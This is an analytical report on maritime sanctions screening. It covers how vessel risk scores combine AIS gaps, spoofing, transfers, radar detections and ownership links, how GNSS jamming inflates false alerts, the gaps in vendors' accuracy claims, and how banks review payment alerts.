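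This score measures whether a visit was feasible and contains no evidence that one took place. The same gap in tracking may have another explanation. *Online Event Recognition from Moving Vessel Trajectories* (2016) describes an earlier rule based on the assumption that the ship took the shortest path between the points where it disappeared and reappeared. If those points are close together and the gap is long, the rule flags a suspicious delay at sea. The same ship may therefore have made a 500 km round trip according to the score, but hardly moved according to the earlier rule.

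### False positions

A ship can also broadcast a false position. The simplest check is to calculate the ship's speed from the distance and time between two successive positions. If a tanker appears to cover 400 km in two hours, its speed would be about 108 knots, which is too fast for a tanker, so at least one of the positions is wrong. A track that crosses dry land is also wrong, which is why *DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) includes coastlines among the evidence that detection software should use.

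Neither check shows why the position is wrong. Faulty equipment and jamming can produce impossible tracks, and some researchers discard them as noise. Bai and colleagues, for example, delete any record with a reported speed above 20 knots, although elsewhere they use unusual speeds and detours as possible signs of a false track.

A false track that moves at a sensible speed over open water will pass both tests. Finding it requires a second source, usually satellite radar. Global Fishing Watch, which analyses ship tracking data, checked four tankers whose AIS signals placed them in the Black Sea. One of them, the *Tivy Gold*, was missing from eleven radar images that should have shown it in February, March and early April 2023. The absences fell in two periods, and radar detected the ship normally before, between and after them. All four tankers were around 180 metres long, too large for this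 kind of radar to miss. Eleven absences are much stronger evidence of a false track than an odd speed is, but they do not show where the ship went or what it carried.

### Ship-to-ship transfers

When two ships are both broadcasting, software looks for tracks that come together slowly and stay together. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Illegal Transshipment Identification* describes a rule from an earlier article that flags two vessels, other than pilot boats and tugs, that stay within 100 metres of each other at under 5 knots for more than four minutes, far from ports and coast. The four-minute threshold is a guess based on the shortest meeting in the earlier article's results, which lasted 241 seconds, because that article gave no minimum duration.

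Pumping a cargo of crude oil takes many hours, so a four-minute rule will catch many meetings that have nothing to do with oil. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach* sets even looser limits to avoid missing anything, then groups the meetings by their characteristics to find better limits. Providers that use different limits can therefore count very different numbers of "transfers" in the same traffic.

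If neither ship is broadcasting, there are no tracks to compare, so Bai and colleagues look for ships whose long gaps in broadcasting overlap. They extend each ship's last known heading in a straight line and treat any crossing ahead of both ships as a possible meeting place. The assumed meeting time is the midpoint of the overlap.

Suppose ship A is silent from hour 0 to hour 48 and ship B from hour 12 to hour 60. Both are silent from hour 12 to hour 48, so the method assumes they meet at the midpoint, hour 30. If the crossing point is 180 km from where A disappeared and 90 km from where it reappeared, A must average 6 km/h to get there and 5 km/h afterwards. The method uses the higher speed, about 3.2 knots. Almost any tanker can reach that speed, so A gets a high score.

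The software repeats this for every other ship with an overlapping gap and keeps the lowest required speed. A ship that loses contact in a busy area has more potential partners, so other ships' behavior can raise its score. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that real ships don't travel in straight lines at constant speeds, and suggest adding satellite images.

### Ships that appear on radar but not on AIS

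Radar satellites can detect ships at night and through cloud. To find ships that aren't broadcasting, software uses AIS data to estimate where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite took the image, then matches those positions to the ships in the image. Any ship without a match is an unmatched detection, often called a "dark vessel". Automatic matching makes mistakes, so human analysts also checked the results for *xView3-SAR* (2022), a dataset of 991 radar images.

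Unmatched ships are common. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* detected about 63,300 vessels at any given moment between 2017 and 2021. Around half were not fishing vessels, and 21–30% of that non-fishing activity did not appear in public tracking data. That is roughly 7,000 to 11,000 ships at a time, several times the 1,488 vessels in the Ukrainian register mentioned earlier, so most of them cannot have been sanctions evaders.

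Many of these ships were probably too small to need AIS, which international rules require on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates a ship's tonnage from its radar image, which helps show whether the ship was required to broadcast.

A radar image doesn't include a ship's name or IMO number. gCaptain reports that one platform recorded more than 35 million detections in two years, and that an analyst still has to identify the vessel in each one that matters. A detection can't raise any ship's score until the vessel is identified. One way to narrow the search is to start with a ship that has stopped transmitting. *Sea-cret Agents* (Bavikadi, Shakarian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns rules from past behaviour and uses them to propose areas where such a ship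 may have gone.

Newer sensors can also produce false alerts. *Sea-Scan* (2026) uses a model to detect passing ships from vibrations in a seabed cable. AIS showed no ship for 4,343 of the recordings, but the model flagged 42 of them, which the paper presents as candidate dark vessels. In the paper's test, however, the model flagged 1.98% of recordings that contained only noise. At that rate, it would flag about 86 of the 4,343 even if no ship had passed, so all 42 could be false alerts.

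### Combining the signals

The simplest way to combine signals is to give each one points and add them up. Analysts can follow the arithmetic, but somebody has to choose the point values, and there is seldom a good way to check them.

Bai and colleagues combine rules with clustering, starting with a score for every trip a tanker makes. A trip to or from a port in a sanctioned country scores one point if sanctions were in force at the time. Any other trip gets half a point for suspicious gaps in tracking and half a point for unusual movement, such as low average speed or long detours. They average these scores for each tanker and add four more features: how often it sat idle, its age, the size of its operator's fleet, and the safety ranking of its flag. A clustering algorithm then sorts the tankers into two groups by how similar their features are, and Bai and colleagues label the more suspicious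 group "dark".

This avoids the need for a list of known evaders. But the algorithm always produces two groups, even if every tanker obeys the law. The first rule also penalises lawful trade. Bai and colleagues mention the *Sino Star*, a tanker that called at St Petersburg in early 2023 and complied with the price cap. They say such cases call for further criteria, but their scheme still gives the trip a score of 1, however openly the ship behaved.

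Averaging a vessel's voyage scores can also hide differences between voyages. A tanker that alternates between lawful Russian voyages, which score 1, and ordinary voyages, which score 0, would average 0.5, the same as a tanker that has a suspicious gap on every trip and scores 0.5 each time. A tanker with one smuggling run and 19 clean voyages would average at most 0.05.

Another approach is to train a classifier on ships that governments have already sanctioned. The developer treats listed ships as positive examples and other ships as negative ones, and the model learns which features separate the two. It therefore learns to predict listing rather than evasion, and an evader that no government has noticed is treated as a negative example. Listings also depend on political choices. A model trained on recent American listings would learn little about Russian tankers, since the United States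 has stopped adding them.

Studying only sanctioned ships can exaggerate how well a behaviour predicts sanctions. *AIS spoofing* (2025), a study of nearly 1,000 sanctioned vessels by the data company Kpler, reports that 80.1% of ships caught broadcasting false positions were sanctioned within a year, compared with 32% for undeclared ship-to-ship transfers. If every ship in the sample was eventually sanctioned, these figures show how quickly sanctions followed the behaviour but give little indication of how likely they were. Suppose 400 ships broadcast false positions, of which only 100 were ever sanctioned, 80 of them within a year. A study of the sanctioned ships would report 80%, but the true chance of being sanctioned within a year would be 80 in 400, or 20%.

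Ownership graphs add a ship's connections to its risk score. The software links ships to their owners, managers and business partners, marks the listed ones, and raises the risk scores of those connected to them, directly or through others. *Prediction of ESG Compliance using a Heterogeneous Information Network* (2018) uses this method to predict which firms will be added to exclusion lists. Its motivating case is a firm involved in illegal exports to North Korea. The firm managed several ships and had a partner whose vessels belonged to another company, and listing the firm alone did not stop the trade.

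A graph can only use links that somebody has recorded. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) tested whether software could recover hidden ownership from the structure of leaked offshore records. For isolated owners, who make up most of the data, the software did no better than chance. An evader who puts each tanker into a new company with no visible connections may therefore go undetected by the graph, while a legitimate ship with a well-documented link to a bad partner gains risk points.

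### One grade for two different ships

The points below are invented, but the signals are ones that providers commonly use.

| Signal | Points | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years old | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Flag with a poor safety record | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| AIS gap of over 12 hours | 10 each, up to 30 | 30 | 0 |
| False position | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Transfer with a sanctioned ship | 20 | 0 | 20 |
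| **Total** | | **60** | **60** |

Ship A is an old tanker on lawful business that regularly crosses an area of poor satellite reception. Ship B is five years old and sails under a respected flag, but radar showed that it was not at the position its AIS reported, and it later transferred cargo with a listed vessel. An analyst who saw these signals would investigate B first, but both ships score 60, so the score alone gives no reason to do so.

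Raising the points for a false position to 80 would separate these two ships, but it would also give 80 points to any ship whose position had been distorted by someone else's jamming. A better remedy is to show each signal separately, with the strength of the evidence for it.

A single grade can also mix different kinds of risk. In *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, Heij and Knapp found very little correlation between a ship's probability of being detained by inspectors and that of having a serious incident. They recommend using both probabilities to decide which ships to inspect. Age can also indicate two kinds of risk. Starboard's *Risk indicators* grades ships by age because old ones wear out and break down, whereas Bai and colleagues count age because the owner of an old tanker has less to lose if a government seizes it. A marine insurer may care about both risks, but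 a bank checking a payment mainly needs to know about the second.

Some public systems have better-documented components. MonitorFish's *Risk factor*, the documentation for a fisheries-control tool, explains that the tool's probability score is based on the results of each vessel's past inspections. Those results are far better evidence than a sanctions listing, because an inspector has checked whether the ship broke the rules.

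### What commercial providers disclose

*The turning tides* (Subasic, Ampatzidis and Li, 2025) lists Kpler's score bands for ships: below 50 is low risk, 50–59 is "emerging", 60–80 "elevated", 81–99 "severe", and 100 or more "critical". It puts 71 ships in the top band but doesn't give the number of points each signal earns. In *The new face of maritime risk* (2025), Kpler says that ships can also "inherit" risk through geography, timing and cargo networks, even if their activities look legitimate.

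As evidence that the scores work, Subasic and colleagues report that governments sanctioned 42 of 302 ships (14%) within about two months of Kpler identifying them as at risk. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar ships outside the group were sanctioned over the same period. Their showcase example, the tanker *Aquaris*, is weaker evidence. They say its warning signs built up to a peak in mid-2025, but they date its US listing to 6 February 2025. If that date is right, much of the behaviour came after the listing it was supposed to predict.

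Pole Star's index runs the other way, from 0 ("Hard Dark") to 5 ("Transparent"). According to Marine Link's *Pole Star Global Launches Maritime Transparency Index* (2026), a machine-learning model scores more than 40,000 vessels each quarter on three components. The first covers the ship's history, including its age, flag changes and detentions. The second covers reporting gaps and false positions, and the third covers voyage behaviour such as port calls, ship-to-ship transfers and unexplained delays. Publishing these components helps users see why a ship scored badly, but a quarterly score may miss recent conduct. Pole Star's comparison with credit ratings is also too favourable, because a lender eventually finds out whether a borrower has repaid, while a user of the index may never find out whether a ship broke sanctions.

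Windward's *Vessel Screening* promises "go / no-go outcomes" instead of a numerical score. Windward says it runs its behavioural models daily, checks over 1,000 configurable lists, and traces ownership through up to seven levels. Customers set their own thresholds, so the same ship can be a "go" for a trader and a "no-go" for its bank on the same day. This is reasonable if the two firms have different obligations, but it means the result reflects the customer's policy as well as the ship's behaviour.

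Windward also sells MAI Expert, which writes summaries explaining why the system flagged a vessel. According to the company, the summaries combine its own data with public information and help users decide whether to escalate or reject. They can save an analyst from reconstructing a year of voyages, and the public sources may add new information, such as a news report about the owner. But the part that restates Windward's signals adds no independent evidence. If an AIS gap came from poor reception, a well-written summary that calls it "dark activity" makes the mistake more convincing. Windward says every risk comes with evidence and traceability, so an analyst should be able to check the underlying record, but its product page gives no error rate for the summaries.

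Lloyd's List Intelligence supplies some of the data that others use in their scores. Bai and colleagues, for example, took ship ages and operators' fleet sizes mainly from its Seasearcher platform. An error in a widely used database like this can affect several scores at once, so agreement between two providers is less reassuring if both bought the same data.

### Nordic Warden

Governments also use vessel risk scores. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries, activated its Nordic Warden system after the Estlink 2 undersea cable in the Baltic was damaged on Christmas Day 2024. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*, Nordic Warden uses AI to assess AIS and other data and calculate the risk posed by each vessel entering an area of interest. At launch, staff at the force's headquarters were monitoring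 22 such areas, including parts of the English Channel, the North Sea and the Baltic.

Operators enter known shadow-fleet ships into the system so they can watch these ships closely near those areas. If the system flags a potential risk, it tracks the ship in real time and sends a warning to the member countries and NATO allies. The government has not published the formula or the full list of inputs.

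Nordic Warden assesses whether a ship threatens a cable or pipeline, not whether it carries sanctioned oil. A ship on lawful business can damage a cable by dragging its anchor, while a tanker can evade sanctions for years without damaging one. Allied forces watch a ship more closely after a Nordic Warden warning, whereas a bank or insurer may refuse a ship's business because of a high sanctions risk score.

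## When maritime signals are wrong, and how their accuracy is tested

Many of the signals behind a ship's risk score have innocent explanations, but a bank that turns the ship away because of its score assumes they indicate wrongdoing. Even Windward, which sells vessel screening, says in *The Real Cost of False Positives in Maritime Screening* that most AIS gaps are unintentional.

### Innocent explanations for each signal

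Crowded waters, such as the English Channel and the Singapore Strait, cause many AIS gaps, as do faulty equipment and patchy satellite reception. IHS Markit's *As Illicit Shipping Becomes More Prevalent, How Banks Can Best Respond* (2020) adds severe weather, poor line of sight on inland waterways, and ships switching AIS off to avoid sparks while discharging liquefied natural gas.

Crews also switch AIS off for their own safety, which is now understandable in the Strait of Hormuz. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026), a security bulletin for merchant ships, recorded three attacks there in the four days to 24 September, one of them fatal, and noted that Iranian forces put particular pressure on ships with AIS on. The Center expected ships in the neighbouring Gulf of Oman to keep AIS on "unless constrained by security threats", and Gulf News' *Hormuz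 attacks rise as Iran steps up pressure on shipping, UKMTO warns* (2026) reports the same exception in the November bulletin. If a tanker goes silent for a night near Hormuz, its AIS record looks the same whether it is hiding from sanctions authorities or from drones.

False positives often occur because someone else's transmitter interferes with a ship's satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the ship's receiver can't calculate its position, which usually leaves a gap in the AIS record. Spoofing sends counterfeit satellite signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position, which the ship's AIS then broadcasts even though the crew hasn't falsified anything. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched the AIS records of more than 367,000 vessels for spoofing that hit many ships at once. The affected ships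 included the *Astoria Grande*, a cruise ship that sails between Sochi, Istanbul and Trabzon. Its track off Sochi turned into circles so often that it was nearly unreadable.

Spoofing can also make ships appear to meet when they did not, because it often moves the reported positions of many ships to the same false point. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) detects spoofing by looking for at least two ships whose reported positions jump from the same area, about 10 km in radius, to destinations within about 10 metres of each other. A rule that flags slow ships within 100 metres of each other could record such a pair as a cargo transfer, even if the ships were kilometres apart.

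Port calls have the same problem. In *When the Map Lies*, Hadjinikolis, who works on ship tracking at the energy-data company Vortexa, describes how one error spreads. A false position suggests that a tanker crossed the Strait of Hormuz. The software infers a port call from the crossing, then a cargo from the port call, and adds the cargo to an estimate of oil flows. To the analyst, the result looks like a fact about the market. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports a real example of false positions from March 2026, when the tracking platform MarineTraffic found ships off the United Arab Emirates that falsely appeared to sail in straight lines towards Hormuz.

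One burst of spoofing can therefore add points to an innocent ship's risk score for a false position, a suspicious transfer and a call at a sanctioned port. An analyst who sees three red flags may think they corroborate each other, even though all three have the same cause.

Mistaken identity also causes false alerts. AIS messages identify a ship mainly by its MMSI, a nine-digit radio number stored in the transmitter, and two ships sometimes broadcast the same one. Software that treats each number as one ship will merge their voyages, so an innocent ship may appear to jump across an ocean or to have visited Iran when only the other ship did. Raymaker and colleagues found other ships using the MMSIs of sanctioned vessels, and say it can be unclear whether the sanctioned ship is hiding its location or another ship is impersonating it. The IMO number would help tell ships apart, but routine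 position messages don't include it.

### How common interference is

Interference with satellite navigation is now routine in the Baltic. In January 2026, fourteen coastal states blamed Russia for it and warned that it endangered all vessels (ČT24, *Čtrnáct zemí varuje před riziky v námořní dopravě kvůli ruskému rušení signálu*). Poland's telecommunications institute recorded major disruption along the country's north coast on 63% of days in August 2026 (Parsonson, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast*, 2026). A measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had by then logged 30 cases for the year, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 11 in 2024 (Dagens PS, *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön*, 2026).

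A single case can last a long time, so thirty cases in most of a year may not be much milder than trouble on 63% of days. A cargo ship's captain reported losing proper GPS for 24 hours between Gdańsk and Gotland on 29 July, where earlier outages had often lasted about 20 minutes. Researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the company GPSPatron found bursts of interference lasting up to 20 hours in the Gulf of Gdańsk, according to Dnes.bg's *Как руската електронна война принуждава корабите да се откажат от GPS?*, which summarises an investigation by The Times. The same article gives an Estonian count of at least 60 ship incidents since the start of 2024. Finland's coast guard keeps no count for the Gulf of Finland but calls interference in its eastern part "practically constant".

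In May 2026 the Finnish Coast Guard reported GPS jamming as far west as Åland and linked it to Russia's efforts to protect its ports from Ukrainian attack. Tastan Sevinc (2026) reports in *Finland warns of increased GPS jamming in Baltic waters, blames Russia* that the jamming affects large ships most, because receivers on small boats sit too low to pick up much of the signal. This complicates sanctions screening because tankers are large and reliable positions are most important near Russian ports.

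Many maps of Baltic jamming rely on aircraft, such as the one in Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, which marks in red the areas where more than 10% of planes had trouble. They are a poor guide to conditions at sea level. Raymaker and colleagues give the usual formula for how far a radio signal travels before the curve of the Earth blocks it:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√height of transmitter + √height of receiver), with heights in metres

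A transmitter 100 metres up can reach a ship's antenna 30 metres above the water from about 64 km away. It can reach an aircraft at 10,000 metres from about 450 km. A red area on an aircraft map may therefore contain ships with perfectly good reception. (The formula is only approximate. An Estonian official quoted by Dnes.bg says the interference carries further over the Gulf of Finland in warm, sunny weather.)

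In the Black Sea, Raymaker and colleagues found between 902 and 2,297 affected vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025, depending on how strictly they defined an anomaly. The worst areas included Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk. A year later, Winkel and colleagues again found spoofing around Novorossiysk and Sevastopol.

The largest figures are from the Gulf, where jamming affected about 1,600 vessels in June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran. On the worst day, almost a quarter of all ships in the region had trouble at least once. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) quotes both figures from Windward. That October, Qatar told ships to stop sailing altogether for about two days because of an untraced GPS fault, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation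 and AIS Interference* (2025).

Interference increased again after war with Iran broke out on 28 February 2026. Schuler cites the Joint Maritime Information Center's count of more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours in March. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that the tracking company Starboard found at least 1,000 civilian ships in difficulty, and that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may have been jamming as well as Iran. An expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that interference affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). That figure presumably includes ships at anchor over a much wider area, since only about 138 ships a day passed through the strait even in 2025, before the war.

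These counts use different units. *Q1 2026 Risk Report* (Gidron, 2026) gives Windward's total for the first quarter of 2026 as nearly a million jamming incidents affecting over 1,100 vessels, or roughly 900 incidents per vessel. That total is little help in estimating how many ships an analyst might misjudge. For that, a firm needs the share of ships in an area that lose their position or broadcast a false one on a given day. Of these counts, Windward's figure of almost a quarter in June 2025 is the closest to that measure.

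### What jamming does to the value of a gap

A gap in a ship's tracking signal is evidence of evasion only to the extent that evasive ships have gaps more often than innocent ones. Jamming weakens this evidence because it causes gaps for innocent ships too.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 voyages, 5% involve evasion. A gap in tracking data appears on 80% of the evasive voyages and 15% of the innocent ones. Software that flags every gap will flag 400 evasive voyages and 1,425 innocent ones, so about 22% of the flagged voyages are evasive. If jamming raises the share of innocent voyages with a gap to 60%, and the share for evasive voyages stays at 80%, the software will flag 5,700 innocent voyages and only about 7% of the flagged voyages will be evasive.

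| | Evasive voyages flagged | Innocent voyages flagged | Share of flagged voyages that are evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reception | 400 of 500 | 1,425 of 9,500 | 22% |
| Jamming | 400 of 500 | 5,700 of 9,500 | 7% |

Analysts now have 6,100 alerts to review instead of 1,825, but only the same 400 evasive voyages are among them. A flagged voyage is only slightly more likely to be evasive than a voyage picked at random, which has a 5% chance. The table slightly understates the software's performance, because jamming would also cause gaps on some of the 100 evasive voyages that had none. If jamming interrupted these at the same rate as innocent voyages, the software would flag about 453 evasive voyages, but they would still make up only 7.4% of alerts.

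The arithmetic is the same as for name matching, except that evasion is far more common in this example than sanctioned customers are at a bank. The weakness here is that jamming makes gaps a poor signal of evasion. In normal conditions, an evasive voyage is about five times as likely as an innocent one to show a gap, but under jamming it is only 1.3 times as likely. Changing the minimum gap length won't fix this if jamming lasts as long as a cargo transfer. The section "What a maritime signal should be allowed to decide" covers how firms should treat gaps during jamming.

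The 80% figure may also be too high. Raymaker and colleagues explain that a sanctioned tanker might falsify its position instead of switching AIS off because insurers and ports watch for gaps in the signal, and the tanker still needs both. If only 40% of evasive voyages showed a gap, the share of flagged voyages that are evasive would fall to 12% even with normal reception, and the software would miss 300 of the 500 evasive voyages.

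Figures from IHS Markit give a rough idea of scale, though they predate the recent jamming. In the 12 months before October 2020, it counted 8,324 vessels that were not under US sanctions but had an AIS gap in an area the US authorities regard as high-risk. Only 339 of them also made a visible call at a sanctioned port. The other 7,985 may include evaders, since an evader would hide such a call, but IHS Markit accepts that not all of the 8,324 were evading sanctions. It says checking one such ship without specialist software can take an hour or more. At an hour each, checking them all would take about five analysts a year.

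### Why the true error rates are hard to find

The percentages in the example are invented. The real ones are hard to establish because confirming evasion requires someone to board the ship, trace the cargo or obtain the contracts, which seldom happens. Even the US Navy, while enforcing a blockade of Iran, had redirected 144 vessels but boarded only two for compliance checks by 1 November 2026, according to Gulf News.

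Developers therefore often use sanctions lists instead, which means treating unlisted evaders as innocent. Listed ships are also a problem, because a government may have listed a ship because of its tracking record. The tanker *Hyperion* broadcast false inland positions near Vladivostok in the winter of 2024–25, while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual. The US, the EU, the UK and others listed it between January and July 2025 for carrying Russian oil using "irregular, high-risk shipping practices", in the words of Raymaker and colleagues. If a model flagged the *Hyperion* for its false positions, developers would count the listing as proof that the model was right. But the listing is not independent confirmation if officials relied on those same positions.

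The effect on measured accuracy can be large, and it can go in either direction. In the example, 400 of the 500 evasive voyages had a gap. If the authorities identify only 100 of the 500, all because of the gap, the software's measured detection rate is 100%, although its real rate is 80%. Only 100 of its 1,825 alerts, or 5.5%, appear to be right, when the true figure is 22%. The other 300 evasive voyages it flagged count as false alerts.

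Wrong listings would distort the results further. If a government listed an innocent ship because of a spoofed track, any software that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

### Published tests of gaps, false positions and satellite images

Researchers mostly test for something narrower than evasion, such as whether a crew switched off AIS or whether a ship was at its reported position, because those answers can sometimes be checked.

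Singh and Heymann (2020) studied gaps in AIS data in *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data*. They trained a neural network to tell normal AIS messages from power outages and suspicious switch-offs, and reported an overall accuracy of about 99.9%. But when an event is rare, even a useless model can have high overall accuracy. If one record in a thousand involves a switch-off, a model that never reports one is also 99.9% accurate.

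The tests also tend to be run in good conditions. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* reviews several such methods, including a neural network of this type tested on data from a single shore station. It finds that they work very well with high-quality data, but only for ships near a station. It also notes that researchers have no shared set of labelled switch-offs for comparing methods. The test that Welch and colleagues ran on their fishing-vessel rule, described earlier, is more useful because it reveals both kinds of error.

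Raymaker and colleagues say that no onboard record exists for checking false positions on a large scale, so they test their spoofing detection method indirectly. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with any reported spoofing, the method flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels and never more than 1%, which is good evidence of a low false positive rate. They also compared the 31 zones of abnormal movement they found with outside reports. Thirteen matched known spoofing, nine had distinctive patterns but no outside confirmation, and nine were only suggestive. The researchers graded the zones themselves and knew which zone they were grading, so the middle group deserves some caution.

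None of this measures how much spoofing the method misses. It ignores displacements under 5 km and episodes shorter than 30 minutes, so the paper calls its totals a lower bound. More importantly for sanctions work, the method identifies spoofing only when many ships appear to move in the same impossible way. It therefore sets aside a tanker that falsifies its own position as a self-spoofer or a faulty transmitter. The paper also looked for sanctioned ships that were probably falsifying their own positions, and found 16 under its strict definition and 215 under its loose one.

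*AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* also points out that an irregularity on one ship could come from a duplicated MMSI, a communication error, a faulty sensor or ordinary operations. An analyst can therefore use neighbouring ships to clear a vessel more easily than to show wrongdoing. If the reported positions of twelve ships jumped together, interference is the likely cause, whereas a jump by one ship alone has several possible explanations.

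Even the requirement that ships move together can fail. Winkel and colleagues found that their tool raised detections around Amsterdam almost daily, including ships that seemed to jump to Africa, and they attribute these mainly to poor data. Near St Petersburg, they found an area of about 25 by 50 km with no reported positions for three days. They say AIS data alone can't show whether interference or poor reception caused the gap.

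Satellite images can settle some of these questions, because they don't depend on what the ship broadcasts. But the tests are often small. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes onboard satellite software that recognises the same ship in two successive images by its size, shape and position. Near Dakar, it matched 8 of 10 ships whose identities AIS had confirmed. With so few ships, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The software also found one ship without AIS in both images, but there was no broadcast identity to check that match against.

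Sharma describes DarkVesselNet, a proposed system that combines satellite images with AIS. According to its status table, the test of matching ships to AIS still needs labelled data. Sharma wants errors near the shore measured separately, because detectors behave differently there than in open water, and keeps "unmatched vessel", "alert" and "illegal" as separate labels. These distinctions are easy to lose in a risk score, where an unmatched object on a radar image can be relabelled a "dark vessel" and then a suspected smuggler without any new evidence.

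### What providers claim

Vendors make bolder claims. Windward's *Mission-Grade Maritime Compliance* advertises 94% accuracy in flagging illicit ship-to-ship transfers, 75% fewer false positives on sanctions-related spoofing, and models that flag 99% of sanctioned vessels before they are officially listed. The page gives no denominator or test set for any of these figures and mentions no outside check.

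The 94% could mean several things. Imagine 1,000 transfers, 50 of them illicit:

- If 94% of the flagged transfers are illicit, 47 correct alerts would come with only three false ones. This would be an impressive result.
- If the software is right about 94% of the illicit transfers and 94% of the lawful ones, it would produce 47 correct alerts and 57 false ones, so more than half would be false.
- If 94% is the share of all transfers classified correctly, software that called every transfer lawful would do better, with 95%.

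Whichever meaning Windward intends, someone had to decide which transfers were really illicit, and a buyer needs to know who did that and how.

A claim of "75% fewer false positives" needs a stated baseline. As with name matching, most of the remaining alerts could still be false. A buyer also needs to know whether the new system finds as many evaders as the old one, because any provider can reduce false alerts by issuing fewer alerts overall.

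The 99% claim has the opposite gap, because it leaves out the ships that Windward flagged but no government sanctioned. Software that flagged every ship would catch 100% of future listings. If governments list 1,400 ships and a provider flagged 1,386 of them beforehand, the result is remarkable if it flagged 2,000 ships in total and poor if it flagged 14,000. It also matters whether the flags came a year before the listings or a day before. And because the test uses listings to judge whether flags were correct, it has the circularity problem described above.

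Windward's models could be better than anything in the published literature, since it has satellite images and ownership records that most academic researchers lack. But Raymaker and colleagues publish their thresholds, and Winkel and colleagues publish their failures in Amsterdam, so readers can judge how far to trust them. A buyer who has only three percentages can't judge how far to trust Windward's models. The buyer could address this by asking for the counts behind each percentage, including the number of ships flagged but never sanctioned.

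### When platforms disagree

Firms that use more than one platform sometimes get contradictory answers. The Maritime Executive's *Fragmented Compliance Systems Increase Sanctions Risk Across Shipping* (2026), a press release by Marcura, says organisations "routinely run multiple screening platforms that return different results on the same counterparty". Their compliance staff then have to reconcile the results by hand. Marcura sells compliance services and argues for shared verification, so it benefits if the problem sounds serious. The release doesn't report how often platforms disagree. Its survey figures measure concern, such as the 86% of maritime executives who worry about undetected risk.

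The claim is still plausible because results depend heavily on choices that platforms make differently. Some AIS suppliers delete implausible positions before passing the data on, as Winkel and colleagues note, so one platform may show a ship jumping across the Baltic while another shows a smooth voyage. Thresholds can matter even more. Using the same data for a single day in the Gulf of Mexico, Raymaker and colleagues counted 13 affected ships under their strict definition and 1,196 under their loose one. Two platforms could differ by that much even if both calculated correctly.

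Disagreement between platforms can be used to calculate a minimum error rate even when no one knows the correct answers. Suppose a firm asks two platforms whether each of 200 ships called at an Iranian port last year, and they disagree about 30. One platform must be wrong each time, so at least 30 of the 400 answers (7.5%) are wrong. This works only for factual questions. If one platform rates a ship "high risk" and the other "medium", they may have different standards. Agreement on the other 170 ships is less informative, because both platforms may have relied on the same false position.

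## What happens to an alert inside a bank, insurer or shipping firm

An alert from a matching name or a ship's suspicious track is not conclusive by itself. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), written by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 large banks, describes an alert as only the first step towards detecting a sanctions risk. TransUnion, an American supplier of alerts, is stricter. The terms in its *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) FAQs* prohibit users from treating an alert as a reason to turn a customer away.

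### From hold to release, rejection or freeze

When a company pays a supplier abroad, its bank normally screens the payment message before committing to the payment. The software checks the payer, the payee and the banks between them, and often ports, ship names and the free text that explains the payment. If anything reaches the threshold, the bank holds the payment and queues the alert for level 1 review.

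Instant euro payments are an exception because they leave no time for a queue. An EU rule quoted by the Electronic Money Association, a trade body (EMA, 2024), requires banks to check their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists every calendar day and bars them from checking the payer or payee again during the transfer. An alert from the daily check therefore concerns a customer's account, not a payment in progress.

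At level 1, the analyst sees the bank's own data next to the list entry. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* tells American firms to do this comparison themselves before contacting the agency. The main steps are:

- Find out whether the alert concerns one of OFAC's lists or a list that someone else maintains.
- If only one of two or more names matches, such as the surname, treat the match as invalid.
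- Compare the whole list entry with everything known about the customer, including address, nationality, passport number, and date and place of birth.
- If much of this information is missing, get it and compare again.
- If several similarities remain, call OFAC's hotline. Otherwise, there is no valid match.

The alert on Mohammad Fayez of New York, from the earlier token-set example, would get past the check on single names because he shares two names with the listed man. But their birth years and countries differ, so an analyst with both records could dismiss the alert in a minute or two.

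Payment alerts are often harder to resolve because the payee is usually another bank's customer and the message may give little more than a name. The analyst then has to ask the other bank for a date of birth or a registration number and wait for the answer.

If a level 1 analyst can't clear the alert, it goes to a level 2 investigator, who can search company registers and earlier payments, ask for contracts and invoices, and check whether a licence covers the transaction. Much of this work involves tracing ownership, because a payee that isn't on a sanctions list may still belong to someone who is.

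The investigation can end in three ways. The bank *releases* the payment if it finds no breach. It *freezes* the money if a listed party has an interest in it. It *rejects* the payment and returns the money if the law forbids the transaction but gives no ground for a freeze. Rejecting a payment that should be frozen can itself cause a breach, because returning money to a listed person gives them access to it.

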